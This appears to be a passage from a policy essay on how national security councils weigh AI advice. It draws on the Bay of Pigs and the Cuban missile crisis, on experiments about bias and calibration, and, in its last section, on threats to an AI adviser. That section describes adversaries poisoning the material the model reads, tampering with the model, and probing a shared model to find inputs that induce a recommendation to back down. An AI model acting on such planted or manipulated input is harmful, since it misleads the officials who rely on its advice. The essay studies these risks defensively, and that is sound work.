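The United Arab Emirates has gone further, though for ordinary government business rather than decisions about war. In September 2026 it launched an AI adviser for its Cabinet (Al Amir, 2026, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*). According to TAG 91.1's *UAE Cabinet adopts AI Advisor System to support decision-making*, the system is meant to support decisions and speed up the study and implementation of projects.

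### How doubts reached Kennedy in 1961 and 1962

Human advice took all of these routes in President Kennedy's decisions on Cuba. In April 1961, about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs to start overthrowing Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Several people had doubted the plan beforehand.

Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, sent President Kennedy memos opposing the Bay of Pigs invasion but said little in the meetings, so the group heard little of his doubts. Robert Kennedy, the President's brother, told him to stop pressing the point because the President had made up his mind.

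Kennedy invited Senator William Fulbright to a meeting on April 4, less than two weeks before the landing, and Fulbright argued strongly against the invasion. Kennedy then asked the others for their views, and most supported going ahead. They didn't examine Fulbright's objections in any depth. This looks a lot like a group getting advice after it has already reached a consensus.

Other doubts got no further than Secretary of State Dean Rusk. His deputy, Chester Bowles, gave him a memo opposing the plan, but Rusk didn't pass the memo on to the President. Rusk also refused to let the State Department's intelligence experts study the plan, because knowledge of it was too tightly restricted.

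The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had judged that an earlier version of the plan had a "fair" chance of success. The general who led their review later explained that he had meant about 30%, but Kennedy could easily misread the word when it reached him. Rantilla's participants felt most confident when experts gave their advice in words. A number would have been much harder for Kennedy to take as encouragement.

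In October 1962, after American spy planes photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba, Kennedy changed how he consulted his advisers. He stayed away from some of their meetings. Advisers who favored an air strike and those who favored a blockade wrote separate papers and criticized each other's. Kennedy also heard from people with direct knowledge. The general who would have commanded the air strike told him that it was not certain to destroy every missile. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, openly disagreed with Kennedy about what the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept.

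Janis used the first case as an example of groupthink and the second as an example of how to avoid it. Historians and political scientists have objected to both readings. In 1998, Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using records that Janis hadn't been able to see. He argued that in 1961 Kennedy was thinking more about politics than about harmony in the group. Canceling a plan he had inherited from President Eisenhower would have made him look weak on Cuba. On this account, Fulbright's advice failed because it didn't solve Kennedy's political problem, and a less cohesive group might have made the same choice.

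Kennedy's advisers may also have misled him. In 1984 Lucien Vandenbroucke analyzed notes by Allen Dulles, who had run the CIA in 1961. The notes suggest that the planners expected Kennedy to send in American forces once the landing was in danger of failing, so they didn't press him about its weaknesses beforehand. If so, Kennedy erred by giving some advisers too much weight, and giving advice more weight, the remedy for groups that discount it, would have made things worse.

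The recordings of the 1962 meetings also complicate the second case. Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, has used them to argue that Kennedy often resisted his advisers. On October 27 most of them opposed trading American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba. That evening Kennedy settled on a secret version of the trade with a few of them, without the others' knowledge. The careful group process may have mattered less than Janis thought, because Kennedy alone judged the advice throughout.

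Two cases can't show which difference between them mattered. In 1961 the CIA presented a finished plan, whereas in 1962 the advisers started with several options and no agreement. The 1962 crisis also ended well partly through luck, so its outcome is weak evidence that the advisers' procedure was good. The episodes are more useful for showing where advice can fail to get through. An AI that warned only Rusk would probably have had as little effect as Bowles did.

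### Experiments with officials and foreign-policy tasks

No published experiment seems to have measured how much weight a national security council, or a realistic simulation of one, gives to an outside adviser, but several studies cover parts of the question.

Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne ran three large experiments on whether groups correct three biases that make individuals more hawkish. The biases were reactive devaluation (thinking less of a proposal because it came from an adversary), a tendency to see harmful acts as deliberate, and a willingness to take bigger risks to avoid a loss. Groups were about as biased as individuals, whether one member decided or all of them decided together, and diverse groups did no better.

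Wayne told the Harvard Gazette, in *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call?* (2022), that the work challenges the idea of groups as "a panacea for improving decision-making". The experiments don't measure advice discounting, because the groups had no outside adviser, but reactive devaluation is similar in that people judge a proposal by its source. If groups don't correct this bias when judging an adversary's peace offer, there is little reason to expect them to correct it when judging advice from a rival department's AI.

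In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analyzed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only about 60% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025).

That is a large error. Forecasters often score probabilities by their average squared distance from the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower scores are better. Saying 90% about statements that are true 60% of the time scores 0.33. On the questions where they felt this sure, the officials would have scored 0.25 if they had said 50% every time.

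Friedman studied individuals and gave them no advice. Still, if overconfidence makes people discount advice, as Wang and Du argue, security officials are likely to discount it a lot. But two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' judgements, and a council could do this training before any meeting.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for automation bias, which means relying on a machine too much and is the opposite of algorithm aversion. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with suggestions from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias was most common among those who knew a little about AI, and it leveled off among those who knew the most. Many senior officials probably know a little about AI, which would put them in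 the group most prone to automation bias.

Military training may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the US Military Academy were better calibrated about AI and less prone to automation bias than the general public. This is useful evidence about future officers, but both studies tested people individually, and the 2026 paper leaves experiments on teams to future research.

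In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues ran a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and compared teams of national security experts with teams simulated by language models. Models and humans agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness changed depending on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion between players or just state what the team would do. Behavior also varied between models.

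The experts didn't consult the models, so this experiment doesn't measure advice-taking either. Its models are also far weaker than today's. Its most relevant finding for a council is that the phrasing of a question can change how hawkish the answer is. The official who writes the prompt may therefore strongly influence advice that everyone else regards as the AI's.

### What may change the laboratory pattern

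Secrecy keeps advisers out of decisions. In 1961, Rusk turned away his own experts to keep the Bay of Pigs plan secret. Today, an AI cleared for classified material could review such a plan without more people learning of it. This may be the best argument for giving a council an AI adviser, but it works only if the AI has access to more than the planners' file. The CIA's papers alone would not have shown an AI in 1961 the planners' unspoken hope that Kennedy would send troops.

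Agencies are rivals, so council members may reject advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. The White House memorandum directs agencies to use models from several vendors, which keeps them from depending on one company. Each department could then also bring its own model and its own answer to the council. Having different models would make the council more likely to notice a mistake, but only if members are willing to believe another department's model.

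Feedback, which closed the gap between groups and individuals in Kim and colleagues' experiment, is also scarce. A council almost never learns whether it chose well, because it can't observe what would have happened if it had chosen differently. It could, however, record how well its AI answers narrower questions that are resolved within months, such as whether a government will fall or a ceasefire will hold. Members would learn something from this about the AI's accuracy, but less about how it performs in an unprecedented crisis.

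Many of a council's questions have no correct answer. Weight of advice is a sensible measure when there is a true number, but whether to risk a war also depends on what the members value, so a council may reject an AI's recommendation because its members want something different. It would make more sense to ask the AI about the facts on which the choice depends. In 1961, one of those was whether Cubans would rise up to support the Bay of Pigs invasion, and Kennedy needed a probability for that far more than another opinion on whether to invade.

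The leader's rank may matter most. Two students in a laboratory are equals, but ministers and cabinet secretaries owe their jobs to the leader they advise. If they guess the leader's view and move toward it, the leader hears that view repeated and may mistake it for independent support.

An AI has no job to lose, so it could in principle disagree when no other adviser will, but whether it does depends on how its owners have set it up. The White House memorandum requires AI to be "steerable", meaning people can shape its behavior to pursue a given set of objectives. This is sensible for a system that carries out orders, but it is a problem for an adviser, because a leader or an agency could use that control to make the AI agree with them.

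A leader also needs some expertise to notice when this is happening. In *No Substitute for Experience* (2017), the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders argues that experienced advisers can't simply make up for an inexperienced president, partly because it takes experience to monitor them. The same probably applies to an AI, since an experienced president is more likely to notice when a plausible answer leaves out something important.

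### When a council should discount an AI

A council has better reasons than a company to discount an AI's advice, because it has enemies who would benefit from corrupting that advice. They might tamper with the model or plant false reports in the material it reads.

Even a small chance that an adversary has altered an AI's advice lowers the weight the council should give it. Suppose the committee of eight from the sales example, with an error variance of 0.5625, consults an AI with an error variance of 0.25, and there is some chance that an adversary has shifted the AI's answer by four times one member's typical error. If the members can't tell when this has happened, the AI's average squared error rises by 16 times that chance.

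| Chance of manipulation | AI's average squared error | Best weight on the AI |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 5% | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 1.85 | 0.23 |
| 28% | 4.73 | 0.11 |

A 5% chance of manipulation halves the best weight to give an AI's advice, but the chance would have to be about 28% to justify the weight of 0.107 that the group-size formula predicts. The risk of manipulation is therefore a good reason to trust an AI less than its track record suggests, but not to ignore it unless manipulation is quite likely.

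Sabotage of a council's AI adviser may be quite likely during a crisis. An adversary who had found a way to corrupt the AI would have no reason to use it on a routine meeting and would probably save it for a crisis. The AI's good record on ordinary questions would then make the council more vulnerable, because the members would have learned to trust the AI.

The company that makes the model is another possible source of interference. Vinh Nguyen, a former AI chief at the National Security Agency, points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that American security agencies run on AI infrastructure they don't own. The government's memorandum tries to address this with contracts that bar companies from disabling a system or materially changing it without official approval. These contracts can deter a company from interfering,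 but they don't help much against a flaw that neither side knows about.

An adversary might also use the same commercial model, in which case each government can ask it what advice the other is likely to get. An adversary could try out different threats and troop movements on its own copy, see which ones lead the model to recommend backing down, and then use them. The advice might be accurate on average and still be dangerous to follow every time, because doing so makes the council predictable. Secret information and a privately adapted model would reduce this risk, but an adversary with a similar model could still learn a good deal.

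Finally, the formulas assume that a council can compromise between two numbers and that mistakes average out over many decisions. But a council must either launch an air strike or not, and it may face only one decision of that kind. It could reasonably want much stronger evidence before accepting an AI's advice to attack than before accepting its advice to wait and gather more information, even if the AI is equally accurate about both.

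One safeguard against tampering is to have analysts answer the same factual questions as the AI without seeing its answers. If the two sets of answers differ widely, someone may have tampered with the AI. But they could also differ because the AI noticed something that all the analysts missed, so the council would still have to find out the reason, and in a crisis it might have only hours to do so.
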